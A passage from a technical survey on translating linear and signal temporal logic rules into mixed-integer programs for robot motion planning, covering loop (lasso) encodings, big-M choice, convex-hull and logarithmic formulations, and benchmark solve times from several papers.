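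Raman and colleagues use the same construction for STL, and a time window that runs past step k continues inside the loop. Their paper prints the last inequality with a plus sign instead of the minus, which would rule out every trajectory.

### Truth values around the loop

"Not", "and" and "or" work as they do in a finite plan. Temporal operators need more care because their truth at one step depends on the next step, and the step after k is somewhere in the loop.

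The formula "eventually φ" is true at step t if φ is true at t or "eventually φ" is true at t+1. In a negation-free formula, with z(t) for φ and e(t) for "eventually φ", this becomes e(t) ≤ z(t) + e(t+1). Using e(k) ≤ z(k) + e(j) for the last step k, where j is the start of the loop, permits circular reasoning. If φ is "the robot is at the charger" and the robot stands still somewhere else forever, every z(t) is 0. Setting every e(t) to 1 still satisfies all the inequalities, because e(t+1) = 1 allows e(t) = 1 at each step before k, and e(j) = 1 allows e(k) = 1.

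The remedy that Wolff and colleagues take from Biere and colleagues is a second set of variables, e′, which follows the loop only once:

- e′(t) ≤ z(t) + e′(t+1) for t = 1, …, k−1
- e′(k) ≤ z(k)
- e(t) ≤ z(t) + e(t+1) for t = 0, …, k−1
- e(k) ≤ z(k) + w(1) + … + w(k), where w(j) ≤ ℓ(j) and w(j) ≤ e′(j)

The variable w(j) can be 1 only for the step at which the loop starts, so e(k) can be 1 only if φ is true at step k or e′ is 1 at the start of the loop. The chain of e′ variables ends at step k, where e′(k) depends only on whether φ is true at that step. If the robot never reaches the charger, e′(k) must be 0, which forces e′(k−1) and every earlier e′ to be 0. Then e(k) must be 0, and so must every earlier e, back to e(0). Checking one pass through the loop is enough because every later pass goes through the same states.

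"Until" works the same way. It keeps the step-by-step recursion of the finite encoding, and the second set of variables again stops at step k.

"Always φ" doesn't need a second set of variables. With a(t) for "always φ", the constraints are a(t) ≤ z(t), a(t) ≤ a(t+1) and, at the end, a(k) ≤ a(j) + 1 − ℓ(j) for every j. The variables still depend on each other in a circle, but they can all equal 1 only if φ holds at every step of that circle, which is what "always φ" means.

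Wolff and colleagues also give a shorter encoding of "always" that omits the link back into the loop and simply sets a(k) = z(k). This is correct at step 0, because the chain from there covers every state of the lasso, but it is wrong for an "always" nested inside another operator, because a chain that starts in the middle of the loop misses the loop's earlier states. With this shortcut, "eventually always φ" would count as true whenever φ holds at step k, even if φ fails everywhere else.

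For two nested patterns that appear often in specifications, they also give separate encodings that are more efficient than the general one. "Again and again φ", or G F φ, is true if φ holds at some step of the loop, and "eventually always φ", or F G φ, is true if φ holds at every step of it. As linear constraints, these require

- for G F φ: ℓ(j) ≤ z(j) + z(j+1) + … + z(k) for j = 1, …, k
- for F G φ: ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(t) ≤ z(t) for t = 1, …, k

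The sum in the F G constraint is 1 exactly when the loop has started by step t.

### Two places to visit forever

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor 3 metres long, at most 1 metre per step. The charger is at 0 metres, and the lab covers everything from 2 metres onwards. The robot starts at 3 metres and must visit both places again and again. Let a(t) now be the binary variable for being at the charger and b(t) the one for being in the lab. With k = 5, the program is

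- x(0) = 3
- x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and −1 ≤ u(t) ≤ 1 for t = 0, …, 4
- 0 ≤ x(t) ≤ 3 for t = 0, …, 5
- x(t) ≤ 3·(1 − a(t)) and x(t) ≥ 2·b(t) for t = 1, …, 5
- ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(5) = 1
- −3·(1 − ℓ(j)) ≤ x(5) − x(j−1) ≤ 3·(1 − ℓ(j)) for j = 1, …, 5
- ℓ(j) ≤ a(j) + … + a(5) and ℓ(j) ≤ b(j) + … + b(5) for j = 1, …, 5

It has 15 binary variables, and only one trajectory satisfies it:

| Step t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
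|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position x(t) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| At the charger, a(t) | | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In the lab, b(t) | | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Loop starts, ℓ(t) | | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot is at 2 metres at steps 1 and 5, so steps 2 to 5 form the loop. Its positions in metres are 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, and then 1, 0, 1, 2 repeats forever.

With k = 4, the solver would find no solution. A round trip between the charger and the lab takes at least four steps, so the loop would have to use all of steps 1 to 4 and return the robot to its starting point at 3 metres. But going from there to the charger and back takes six steps. "No solution" therefore means only that there is no lasso of that length. Increasing k never loses a solution, because the plan can follow the loop for one more step before closing it. For example, with k = 6 the robot ends at 1 metre, where it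 was at step 2. A user can keep increasing k until the solver succeeds, but if no trajectory satisfies the rule, the search will never end.

### Problem sizes and solve times

The earliest of these mixed-integer translations of LTL, in *Optimal Control of Mixed Logical Dynamical Systems with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, had no loop. Karaman, Sanfelice and Frazzoli assumed that after some step every proposition keeps the same truth value forever. G F A and F G A then both mean that A is true in the final state, and a robot cannot alternate forever between two separate places. In their test, which did not require such alternation, a vehicle with four state variables had to reach two rectangles and avoid a third, and its dynamics changed when it crossed a line. The solver CPLEX found a feasible plan in less than a second. The paper does not give the number of steps, so we can infer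 little from this result about how the method scales.

*Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Wolff and Murray, 2013) then covered a fragment of LTL that includes repeated tasks, and the paper with Topcu extended this to all of LTL. In its main experiment, a vehicle must forever avoid obstacles and keep visiting either both A and B or both C and D. With k = 25 steps of 0.35 seconds, the programs had 570 binary variables and 4,800 constraints on average, or a little over 20 binary variables per step. Almost all of the binary variables record which side of a boundary line the vehicle is on, and the loop adds only 25.

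Wolff and colleagues ran this patrol on a laptop for a quadrotor with 10 state variables, a car-like vehicle and chains of integrators with up to 20 state variables. They report that the solver needed a few seconds for simple systems. For larger ones, they say only that it found plans quickly, and that preparing the program took most of the total time. Each result is an average over five random maps that were 85 percent free of obstacles, so the experiment does not show how well the method works in crowded spaces.

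Wolff and colleagues also compared two encodings of "φ until ψ". The encoding by Karaman and colleagues uses a separate variable for every pair of a starting step and a step at which ψ might become true, so the number of variables grows with the square of k, whereas in the recursive encoding it grows in proportion to k. On the task "stay in the safe region until you reach the goal", the recursive encoding's solve times grew much more slowly as k increased. They suggest that SMT solvers might improve the Boolean part further.

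All of these plans are open-loop, meaning the system applies a fixed list of inputs without correcting for errors. This is a bigger problem for an infinite plan than a short one. If the corridor robot drifts by a millimetre per lap, it is a metre off after a thousand laps. In practice, the system needs a feedback controller to follow the lasso, or it has to solve the program again from the measured state.

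### Searching a graph

An older method, described by Tumova and colleagues, does not require the user to choose k. Software first translates the rule into a **Büchi automaton**, a state machine that accepts an infinite sequence if it can pass through certain marked states infinitely often. For the corridor, the automaton could change state when the robot reaches the charger, change again when it reaches the lab, then pass through a marked state and start over. The software combines the automaton with a finite map of the system into a product graph, whose nodes each record the robot's location and the automaton's state. It then searches this graph for a path to a cycle that contains a marked node, and reads the robot's actions from the path and cycle. The result is again a lasso. If the search finds none, no plan exists on that map.

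The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, though Tumova and colleagues note that it is usually much smaller in practice. The finite map is a greater obstacle for continuous systems. Dividing each of the quadrotor's 10 state variables into only 10 intervals would produce 10 billion cells. Wolff and colleagues report that one tool took 22 seconds to build the map for a very simple vehicle, longer than the solver took for the whole problem. However, a map can be reused for many rules and starting positions, while each new one requires a new mixed-integer program. The graph can also represent an unpredictable environment as an opponent in a game, and the answer is then a strategy that reacts to what happens rather than a single trajectory like the lasso.

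Some methods combine the two approaches. *Automaton-Guided Controller Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic* (Wolff, Topcu and Murray, 2013) uses an automaton and a coarse map to split the task into a series of problems, each of which requires reaching one region while avoiding another. *Temporal Logic Motion Planning with Convex Optimization via Graphs of Convex Sets* (Kurtz and Lin, 2023) turns LTL planning into a shortest-path problem in a graph whose nodes are convex regions. It represents the path as a continuous curve, so the robot cannot cut through an obstacle between samples.

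### When a lasso must exist

If a system has finitely many states and some plan satisfies the rule, then some lasso does too. With N system states and m automaton states, the product graph has N·m nodes. An infinite run that obeys the rule passes through some marked node infinitely often. Cutting out detours leaves a path of fewer than N·m steps to that node and a cycle of at most N·m steps back to it, which together form a lasso with fewer than 2·N·m steps. A solver that rules out every lasso below that length has therefore proved that the rule cannot be satisfied. Rahmani and O'Kane (2020), in *What to Do When You Can't Do It All*, prove a similar result for missions with additional, less important wishes, where some lasso is always as good as the best run, even if that run follows no pattern.

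The bound has limited practical use. For a system with 1,000 states and an automaton with 10, it is 20,000 steps, far more than the 25 in the patrol experiment.

When states are continuous, a system may satisfy a rule forever without ever entering a loop. Take the system x(t+1) = x(t)/2 with x(0) = 1. It satisfies "always x > 0", since halving a positive number leaves it positive. But each state is smaller than the last, so no state repeats and the loop constraints have no solution for any k. The same problem can arise with rules that require repeated visits to a region. A point that moves around a circle by 1 radian per step returns to every stretch of the circle again and again but never lands exactly on an earlier position.

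In both cases, the only possible trajectory obeys the rule, but the method fails to find it. Wolff and colleagues acknowledge that their encoding is conservative for this reason and leave calculating upper bounds on k to future work. Neither example has an input. A system that can steer itself back to an earlier state, like the corridor robot, is affected much less because it can usually adjust its path slightly to close the loop. The restriction matters most for systems with few inputs, or with quantities that drift or decay on their own.

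### Regions instead of states

A plan can repeat a sequence of regions instead of exact points. *Control of Mobile Robots Using Barrier Functions Under Temporal Logic Specifications (2019)* describes a plan as a list of sets to reach once, followed by a list of sets to cycle through forever. The robot may enter each set at a different point on every lap. For the point on the circle, a loop between two arcs would be enough.

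This approach requires a controller that can take the robot from every point where it may enter one region to the next region, whereas an ordinary lasso needs only one trajectory. The order of the visits must also be fixed beforehand. The 2019 method accepts an arbitrary order, which is easy to produce but may make the robot travel much further than necessary.

Safety rules can also be handled with an **invariant set**, a set of states in which the system can remain forever. If a finite plan obeys the rule and ends in an invariant set whose states all obey it too, the system can continue safely without repeating any state. In the halving example, the numbers above 0 and up to 1 form such a set. In a more practical example, a robot driving towards a wall at speed v can brake at up to 1 metre per second squared, so it needs v²/2 metres to stop. The states in which the wall is at least that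 far away form an invariant set. If every plan ends in one of them, the robot can always stop in time.

Control engineers have long required the last state of an MPC plan to lie in an invariant set to guarantee stability. Raman and colleagues mention this theory but rely on a sufficiently long horizon instead. Their guarantee for "always φ" holds only if the solver finds a plan at every step. For a rule that restricts only the current state, an invariant terminal set removes this condition if the model is exact, because the rest of the previous plan, extended by one more step inside the set, is always an acceptable new plan.

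Someone has to compute the invariant set beforehand, which becomes difficult as the number of state variables grows. If its boundary is curved, as it is for the braking robot, a linear program needs a polygon that fits inside it. A set that is too small rules out good plans. An invariant set also does not ensure repeated visits, so a patrol still needs some kind of loop.

### The shortest lasso

Every additional step adds binary variables, so users want the smallest k that works. Finding it can be NP-hard even when the system is a finite graph. For example, a robot might have to visit each of n rooms, connected by doors, again and again. A loop of n steps can satisfy this rule only if it enters each room exactly once. Deciding whether such a loop exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

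Rahmani and O'Kane consider missions with a main rule and a ranked list of wishes. They prove that finding the shortest lasso that fulfils the best possible selection of wishes is NP-hard, and so is approximating its length within any constant factor. They therefore use a greedy search that always goes to the nearest place still missing from the loop. On random graphs with 500 nodes and 10 wishes, the greedy search took about 0.0001 seconds. An exhaustive search with a 20-minute limit per case found the shortest lasso in 62 of 100 cases, and in those the greedy lassos were on average 2.35 times as long. For a robot that delivers supplies in a hospital, the greedy search took 202 seconds, and the exhaustive search had not finished after 15 hours.

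A factor of 2.35 may be tolerable where the robot follows such a graph directly. In a mixed-integer program, it would also multiply the number of binary variables by about 2.35, and the worst-case solve time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables.

### Rules about finite sequences

Another option is to change the logic so that its formulas describe finite sequences. "Always" then means "at every step until the end", and "eventually" means "at some step before or at the end". No loop is necessary, but the patterns for endless tasks lose their meaning. G F φ requires that φ hold now or later from every step, including the last, so it reduces to "φ is true at the last step". F G φ reduces to the same condition, so the logic can't distinguish patrolling from settling down. Rahmani and O'Kane encountered this limit with an earlier planner that used a finite-sequence logic to express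 wishes about the robot's behavior. It could not express the wish that a robot entertaining the residents of a retirement home should juggle infinitely often.

Finite sequences are enough for missions that end, such as collecting a cup and taking it to the kitchen. Tumova and colleagues point to co-safe LTL, a fragment in which a finite record can always confirm a rule that is satisfied. Once the rule is confirmed, the robot may do anything, so a plan of fixed length needs no loop variables. For machines that run indefinitely, a rule with a deadline is often closer to what users want than G F φ. "At least once an hour, forever" sets such a deadline, but a planner still needs a lasso, an invariant set or repeated replanning to enforce it forever.

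## Do fewer binary variables or tighter relaxations make the programs faster?

Branch-and-bound is slow when it has many combinations to consider and weak bounds for discarding them. Some encodings use fewer binary variables to reduce the number of combinations. Others rewrite the constraints to get better bounds from the linear relaxation, even if this takes more variables. The tank example shows how much the bounds can differ between programs with the same solutions.

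### The size of M

The tank's "eventually" rule uses the constraint x(t) ≥ 2 − M·(1 − z(t)), and at least one of the four z(t) must be 1. The program above had M = 2, but M = 6 is equally correct. The least pumping that fills the tank is 2 metres in both cases.

With M = 6, every z(t) can equal 1/4 in the relaxation, so that they add up to 1. The constraint then only requires x(t) ≥ 2 − 6·(3/4) = −2.5, which an empty tank satisfies. The minimum of the relaxation is therefore 0, with no pumping. This bound is useless because the amount pumped can never be negative.

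With M = 2, the constraint becomes x(t) ≥ 2·z(t). Summing it over the four steps gives x(0) + x(1) + x(2) + x(3) ≥ 2. Water that enters during the first step counts three times in this sum, at steps 1, 2 and 3, so the least pumping that satisfies it is 2/3 of a metre, all in the first step. The levels are then 0, 2/3, 2/3 and 2/3, and each z(t) is half the level at that step.

A smaller M would be wrong. With M = 1.5, the constraint would require x(0) ≥ 0.5 even when z(0) = 0, but the tank starts empty, so the solver would report that no plan exists.

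For a constraint a·x ≥ b − M·(1 − z), the smallest valid M is the largest value of b − a·x over the permitted states. If each state variable has a lower and an upper limit, one can find M by hand by setting each variable to the limit that makes a·x smallest. For a robot in a room 15 metres wide, "at least 3 metres from the left wall" needs M = 3 and "at least 12 metres from the left wall" needs M = 12. A single M for both would have to be 12, which needlessly loosens the first constraint. For permitted regions with slanted sides, the calculation is a small linear program, and Smith and colleagues solve such programs once, before the controller starts. *From Uncertainty Data to Robust Policies for Temporal Logic Planning* (2018) covers predicates that also depend on an uncertain quantity, and takes the largest value over both the states and that quantity.

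Programs with a robustness variable may need a larger M, because their constraints compare one robustness value with another. In the tank, x − 2 lies between −2 and 1, so M has to be 3.

The dynamics can tighten the limits further. The level is at most 0 at step 0 and at most 1 at step 1, so z(0) and z(1) must be 0. This reduces the relaxation's constraint to x(2) + x(3) ≥ 2 and raises its minimum from 2/3 to 1. Solvers do some of this tightening themselves during presolve, the simplification phase before the search. A large M can also cause numerical errors.

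### The convex hull

The **convex hull** of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, and consists of all weighted averages of its points. No linear relaxation can be smaller than the hull of the solutions without excluding some of them. A linear objective has the same minimum over the hull as over the set, so if the relaxation equals the hull, an ordinary linear program solves the problem. A **tight formulation** is one whose relaxation is close to the hull.

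For the "eventually" choice alone, without the pump, the constraint with M = 2 already gives the hull. The set contains every list of four levels between 0 and 3 in which at least one level is 2 or more. The levels in such a list add up to at least 2, and so do those in any average of such lists. Conversely, every list of four levels between 0 and 3 that add up to at least 2 is an average of lists from the set. The relaxation's minimum is therefore again 2/3, and no other encoding of this choice alone can improve the bound.

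The bound is still weak because it does not account for what the pump can do. The levels (0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3) are the average of (0, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2). The level reaches 2 metres at some step in each of these three sequences, but the pump cannot produce any of them.

Egon Balas's disjunctive formulation, which dates from the 1970s, builds the hull of the choice and the dynamics together. Every choice gets its own copy of all the variables. For the tank, choice i is "the level is at least 2 at step i". It has a weight λᵢ and copies xᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ of the levels, the inputs and the amounts pumped. The constraints are

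- λ₀ + λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ = 1, with every λᵢ at least 0
- xᵢ(0) = 0 and xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + uᵢ(t)
- 0 ≤ xᵢ(t) ≤ 3·λᵢ and −λᵢ ≤ uᵢ(t) ≤ λᵢ
- −vᵢ(t) ≤ uᵢ(t) ≤ vᵢ(t)
- xᵢ(i) ≥ 2·λᵢ
- x(t) is the sum of the four xᵢ(t), and likewise for u(t) and v(t)

These are the original constraints with every constant multiplied by λᵢ. If λᵢ is 0, all levels and inputs in that copy must be 0. If λᵢ is 1, the copy is a complete plan that reaches 2 metres at step i. If λᵢ is between 0 and 1, dividing the copy by λᵢ gives such a plan, so the total is a weighted average of complete plans.

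Copy 0 starts empty and must contain 2·λ₀ at the same step, so λ₀ = 0. Copy 1 can pump at most λ₁ before step 1 but must reach 2·λ₁, so λ₁ = 0. Copies 2 and 3 must reach 2·λ₂ and 2·λ₃, which takes at least that much pumping. The total pumping is therefore at least 2·(λ₂ + λ₃) = 2, which is the true optimum.

Copying the amounts pumped matters because inputs can cancel when plans are averaged. Suppose the program copied only levels and inputs, and calculated the pumping from the averaged inputs. It could then average the plan with levels 0, 1, 2, 1, which costs 3, and the plan with levels 0, 0, 1, 2, which costs 2. At the last step, the first plan pumps water out and the second pumps it in, so these inputs cancel and the average costs only 1.5.

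The table shows the effect on the search, if the solver branches on z(3), then z(2), then z(1):

| Formulation of the tank problem | Minimum of the relaxation | Relaxations to solve |
|---|---|---|
| M = 6 | 0 | 7 |
| M = 2 | 2/3 | 5 |
| M = 2, with z(0) and z(1) fixed at 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Copies for every choice, with dynamics | 2 | 1 |

The copies make the program much larger. The tank has 10 variables, so four copies add 40. With a horizon of 100 steps, 301 variables and 101 choices would produce 30,401 copied variables. The number of copied variables grows with the square of the horizon, even for a single "eventually".

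Rules with several "or" parts are worse, because the hull of the whole rule needs a copy of the variables for every combination of choices. The earlier rule with 21 windows of 6 steps has 6²¹ combinations, about 22 quadrillion, many of them redundant. *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants* (Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani, 2026) gives the example "from both step 0 and step 1, A holds within 2 steps". Only three of its nine combinations are needed: A at step 1, A at step 2, or A at both step 0 and step 3. Even so, a long rule with many overlapping windows needs too many copies to write out, so practical tight formulations copy variables for only some of the choices.

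### A logarithmic number of binary variables

Kurtz and Lin took the opposite approach in 2022. Their encoding uses no binary variables for "and" and only log₂(N+1), rounded up, for an "or" with N parts. It essentially numbers the choices in binary, a method from earlier work by Vielma and Nemhauser in integer programming.

The tank's four steps have the binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11, so two binary variables ζ₁ and ζ₂ are enough to select one. The z(t) become continuous and must add up to 1, and the digits restrict them:

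- z(2) + z(3) ≤ ζ₁ and z(0) + z(1) ≤ 1 − ζ₁
- z(1) + z(3) ≤ ζ₂ and z(0) + z(2) ≤ 1 − ζ₂

If ζ₁ = 1 and ζ₂ = 0, only z(2) can be positive, so it must be 1. The "+1" in the general formula covers the case where the "or" is part of a larger formula that does not need it to hold, so none of its parts has to hold. For an "eventually" over 101 steps, the encoding needs 7 binary variables instead of 101.

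The relaxation does not get tighter. For any z(t) that add up to 1, some fractional ζ₁ and ζ₂ satisfy the constraints above, so with M = 2 the tank's bound is still 2/3. Branching does change, because setting ζ₁ = 0 excludes half the steps, while setting z(3) = 0 excludes only one. But some branches leave steps that have little in common. Setting ζ₂ = 1, for example, leaves steps 1 and 3, and the next relaxation can still mix them.

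Kurtz and Lin tested the encoding on a simulated robot with limited speed and acceleration in a 15-by-15-metre room. The baseline was the standard encoding, which has one binary variable for each predicate at each time step. They used Gurobi 9.5.1 with default settings on a laptop. In four separate tasks, the robot had to visit one of two targets and a goal region, in either order, while avoiding an obstacle; reach a goal through narrow passages; visit one target from each of five groups; and collect keys before passing through doors.

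| Task | Steps | Binary variables, standard | Binary variables, logarithmic | Seconds, standard | Seconds, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets | 25 | 1,216 | 89 | 0.662 | 0.579 |
| Two targets | 50 | 2,616 | 166 | 749 | 13.3 |
| Narrow passages | 25 | 624 | 318 | 2.27 | 5.92 |
| Narrow passages | 50 | 1,124 | 619 | 168.8 | 158.1 |
| Five groups | 25 | 1,144 | 441 | 3.36 | 16.8 |
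| Five groups | 50 | 2,244 | 846 | over 7,500 | 2,666 |
| Keys and doors | 25 | 3,432 | 2,355 | 8.46 | 8.75 |
| Keys and doors | 50 | 11,832 | 8,433 | over 7,500 | 1,392 |

The logarithmic encoding always had fewer binary variables, but at 25 steps it was slower on three of the four tasks and took five times as long on the one with five groups. At 50 steps it was faster on all four, by a factor of 56 on the two-target task but only 6 percent on the narrow-passage task.

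The structure of the formulas explains some of this. Numbering the choices saves many binary variables when an "eventually" has a long window, but few when the rule has many small choices at every step. For example, staying outside a rectangular obstacle needs 3 binary variables per step instead of 4, so four obstacles over 26 time points take 312 of the 318 binary variables in the narrow-passage task. Reaching the goal takes the other 6.

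The number of binary variables is also a poor guide to difficulty across tasks. At 50 steps, the logarithmic program for keys and doors had ten times as many binary variables as the one for five groups, but Gurobi solved it in about half the time.

Kurtz and Lin suspect that the standard encoding does well on short horizons because presolve can use its additional variables to simplify the program. They tested this on the narrow passages problem with 25 steps. Switching presolve off increased the solve time from 2.27 seconds to more than an hour for the standard encoding, and from 5.92 seconds to about a minute for theirs. This is only one problem, but it shows that comparisons of encodings partly measure how well each one suits a particular solver.

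They also found that the way a formula is written affects how many binary variables it needs. The formula "a or b or c" needs 2, whereas "a or (b or c)" needs 4, so their software can merge nested operators of the same kind. Merging consistently reduced the number of binary variables but not always the solve time, and they used it in the experiments only where it helped.

An exact reformulation that Bahari Kordabad and colleagues examine removes the binary variables altogether. It replaces each "or" with continuous weights that add up to 1, and multiplies each weight by the robustness of the corresponding part. These products make the program nonconvex, so a local solver can get stuck. In their example, a point starts at 0, can move at most 1 in either direction, and has to end within 0.5 of either 2 or −1. Only the goal at −1 is within reach. If the solver's initial guess is above 0.5, it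 is closer to 2 than to −1, so the solver can shift the weight to the goal at 2, move the point to 1 and stop there without a valid plan. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues conclude that the program still contains the choices implicitly, in the weights.

### More binary variables and a tighter relaxation

A year before the logarithmic encoding, Kurtz and Lin (2021) deliberately increased the number of binary variables in *A More Scalable Mixed-Integer Encoding for Metric Temporal Logic*. Metric temporal logic is LTL with time limits. Their robot moves on a grid, where it can stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one.

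The standard encoding has a binary variable for every cell at every step. If the robot is in a cell at step t, the constraints require it to be in that cell or a neighbouring one at step t+1. In the relaxation, where the variables can be fractional, part of the robot can still jump to a distant cell. Suppose the robot starts in cell 2 of a long corridor. At step 1, half of it can be in cell 1 and half in cell 3. At step 2, half a robot in cell 2 satisfies the constraints for both cells, because cell 2 is next to both. The other half can then be anywhere, such as in cell 9.

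The tighter encoding has a binary variable for every possible move at every step. Whatever moves into a cell must move out of it or stay there at the next step, so the half robot in cell 3 can now only reach cells 2, 3 and 4. Kurtz and Lin prove that the bound is never worse than that of the standard encoding. If the regions do not overlap, the relaxation is exact for rules that combine "always" with "eventually" or "until" conditions that apply at one fixed step. Such rules only forbid certain cells at certain steps, which leaves a shortest-path problem that linear programming can solve.

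The **relaxation gap** measures how tight a relaxation is. It is the difference between the true optimum and the relaxation's minimum, divided by the true optimum. For the tank, the gap is 1 with M = 6, 2/3 with M = 2, and 0 with the full set of copies.

In the simplest test, the robot had to reach a goal within 15 steps and avoid an obstacle until then. The standard encoding had 1,600 binary variables, which matches 100 cells at 16 time points. The tighter encoding had 11,760, which matches 784 possible moves at each of 15 steps. Gurobi 9.0.3 took 12.7 seconds with the standard encoding and 0.47 seconds with the tighter one. When the robot also had to visit one of two targets, the times were 25.9 and 0.61 seconds. On a larger map with six types of waypoint, the standard encoding took 1 hour 25 minutes and the tighter one took 26 seconds.

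Kurtz and Lin also generated ten random maps at each difficulty level, with more target groups and obstacles at the harder levels. The tighter encoding always took less than 5 seconds, while the standard one took more than a minute on the hardest maps. In another test with longer horizons, the tighter encoding was again consistently faster. It was also faster than the SMT solver Z3, which only had to find a valid path, not the best one. Kurtz and Lin report no case in which the tighter encoding was clearly slower. On one very small problem, both mixed-integer encodings took less than 0.01 seconds.

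The gaps remained large. In the simplest test, the gap fell from 0.9999 to 0.94, so even the tighter relaxation gave a bound of only 6 percent of the true cost. This is because the encoding treats motion precisely but adds up fractional visits to the goal over all the steps, much as in the tank example. Kurtz and Lin point out that this task is a shortest-path problem, so a still tighter encoding could exist. The bound at the start of the search seems too weak to explain the 27-fold speedup alone. The bounds probably improve much faster after a few branches, because fixing the robot's cell at one step forces the rest of its path to connect to that cell.

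The method needs a finite map, and the number of variables grows with the number of possible moves. The number of variables is manageable on a flat grid, where each cell has at most eight neighbours, but not for a quadrotor with 10 state variables.

### Formulas as networks

Kurtz and Lin returned to tight relaxations and continuous motion in their 2023 work on graphs of convex sets. They describe the 2021 encoding as the basic idea, and the new relaxation as so tight that convex optimisation followed by rounding can solve the problem. Each node of the graph combines a convex region with a state of the rule's automaton, so a single path represents both progress through the rule and motion through space. *Signal Temporal Logic Motion Planning via Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026) extends the approach to STL.

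Logic Network Flow also turns the formula into a network, but it remains a mixed-integer method. *Optimization-based Task and Motion Planning under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the usual logic tree, in which constraints link the truth value of each formula to those of its parts. In the network, the predicates are linear constraints on the edges. For the tank, the network could have four parallel edges from start to finish, each requiring the level to be at least 2 at a particular step. One unit of flow must travel from start to finish, and the edge it takes determines which condition applies.

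The relaxation is tighter than that of the logic tree when a second network describes the system's motion. A later summary by Lin, Ren and colleagues, *Accelerating Large-scale Temporal-Logic-based Task and Motion Planning with Logic Network Flow*, calls the improvement provable and reports that the solver explored fewer branches in tests with several robots. *Towards Tighter Convex Relaxation of Mixed-Integer Programs* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework from STL to temporal-logic specifications more broadly. Fewer branches do not guarantee a shorter solve time, since each relaxation takes longer to solve in a larger program.

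### Hybrid zonotopes

*Motion Planning with Metric Temporal Logic Using Reachability Analysis and Hybrid Zonotopes* (Thompson, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison, with the 2022 logarithmic encoding as its baseline. A **zonotope** is a convex, symmetric shape formed by adding line segments together. A hybrid zonotope also has linear equations, which can cut the shape, and binary variables, which can switch between pieces, so it can represent any union of flat-sided regions.

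Thompson and colleagues divide the map into regions and give each region one binary variable per time step. At each step, exactly one of these variables is 1. They then calculate the set of all trajectories the system can follow. The formula adds no further binary variables. "Eventually reach the goal" requires the goal's variables to add up to at least 1 over the time window, and "always stay in the region" requires that region's variables to add up to the number of steps in the window. The encoding needs no big-M constraints.

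Their encoding of "until" is also compact. For "φ until ψ", ψ may become true for the first time at a step only if the average of φ's binary variables over the earlier steps of the window is 1. This takes one inequality per step, whereas a common encoding lists every step at which ψ could become true. Even within this method, there is a trade-off between size and tightness, because averaging loosens the relaxation. If φ holds at two of four earlier steps, the relaxation lets ψ's variable be 0.5, whereas a separate inequality for each earlier step would force it to 0.

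The benchmark was the keys-and-doors task, except that the robot had to be at the goal at the last step and the objective did not include robustness. Thompson and colleagues ran Gurobi on a desktop computer and stopped it when the plan was provably within 1 percent or 50 percent of the optimum.

| Steps | Seconds to 50%, logarithmic | Seconds to 50%, zonotopes | Seconds to 1%, logarithmic | Seconds to 1%, zonotopes |
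|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 5.96 | 4.05 |
| 35 | 5.51 | 1.57 | 10.94 | 5.61 |
| 40 | 15.54 | 3.13 | 31.71 | 34.80 |
| 45 | 37.49 | 5.09 | 166.27 | 151.60 |
| 50 | 85.40 | 13.71 | 2,696.67 | 112.37 |

The zonotope encoding was slower at 25 steps with both tolerances and at 40 steps with the 1 percent tolerance. It was faster in the other nine comparisons. With the 1 percent tolerance, it was 24 times as fast at 50 steps but only 9 percent faster at 45, and it solved the 50-step problem faster than the 45-step one. Such jumps are common in branch-and-bound, where a small change can alter the search path, so a single solve time is weak evidence. The results for the looser tolerance are more regular, and they are relevant to a robot that must replan quickly and can accept an imperfect plan.

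After presolve, the zonotope programs had roughly a tenth as many binary variables as the logarithmic ones. They also avoid big-M constraints, so the benchmark cannot show how much of the speedup comes from fewer binary variables and how much from tighter relaxations.

The main limitation is that only one region can be active at each step, so a robot standing where two target regions overlap counts as being in only one. Thompson and colleagues suggest treating the overlap as a separate region, which would add binary variables.

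### When each strategy wins

Calculating the smallest valid M for each constraint is always worthwhile because it adds no variables, removes no solutions and requires solving at most a few small linear programs.

For horizons of about 25 steps, the standard encoding is a reasonable choice. At this length, it was faster than the logarithmic encoding on three of Kurtz and Lin's four tasks, and the logarithmic encoding was faster than zonotopes. Most of these differences were a few seconds or less, so they matter mainly for controllers that re-solve the program at every step.

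Reducing the number of binary variables helps most with rules that have long "eventually" or "until" windows and few other choices, like the two-target task. It helps little with obstacles, which create choices among only a few options at every step. Smith and colleagues, whose task sequences need binary variables in proportion to the horizon, also plan to adopt the logarithmic encoding.

Tighter relaxations speed up the programs more than fewer binary variables do when the system moves through a moderate number of cells or regions, each with few neighbours, because the program can then describe the motion as a flow. Engineers have also found tight formulations for the rules of power-plant scheduling. For systems with many continuous state variables, the copies of those variables or the map of regions becomes too large, and modelers have to choose which constraints to tighten.

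The evidence for tighter relaxations is somewhat stronger, since the 2021 encoding had seven times as many binary variables as its baseline and was still 27 times as fast. But that evidence comes from grid worlds, and neither of Kurtz and Lin's papers compares the logarithmic encoding with the flow encoding on the same problem.

The two strategies can also be combined. Numbering the choices in binary leaves the relaxation unchanged, so one can apply it to the weights λᵢ in Balas's formulation. The tank example would then have two binary variables and a bound of exactly 2. The formulation would still need its copies of the variables, which are the larger computational burden for long rules.

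## What can be done when the program is too large to solve?

Tighter encodings make larger problems solvable, but no encoding removes the underlying difficulty. Planning from STL rules is NP-hard because every satisfiability problem of propositional logic is a planning problem in disguise. A satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false for p, q and r makes a formula such as

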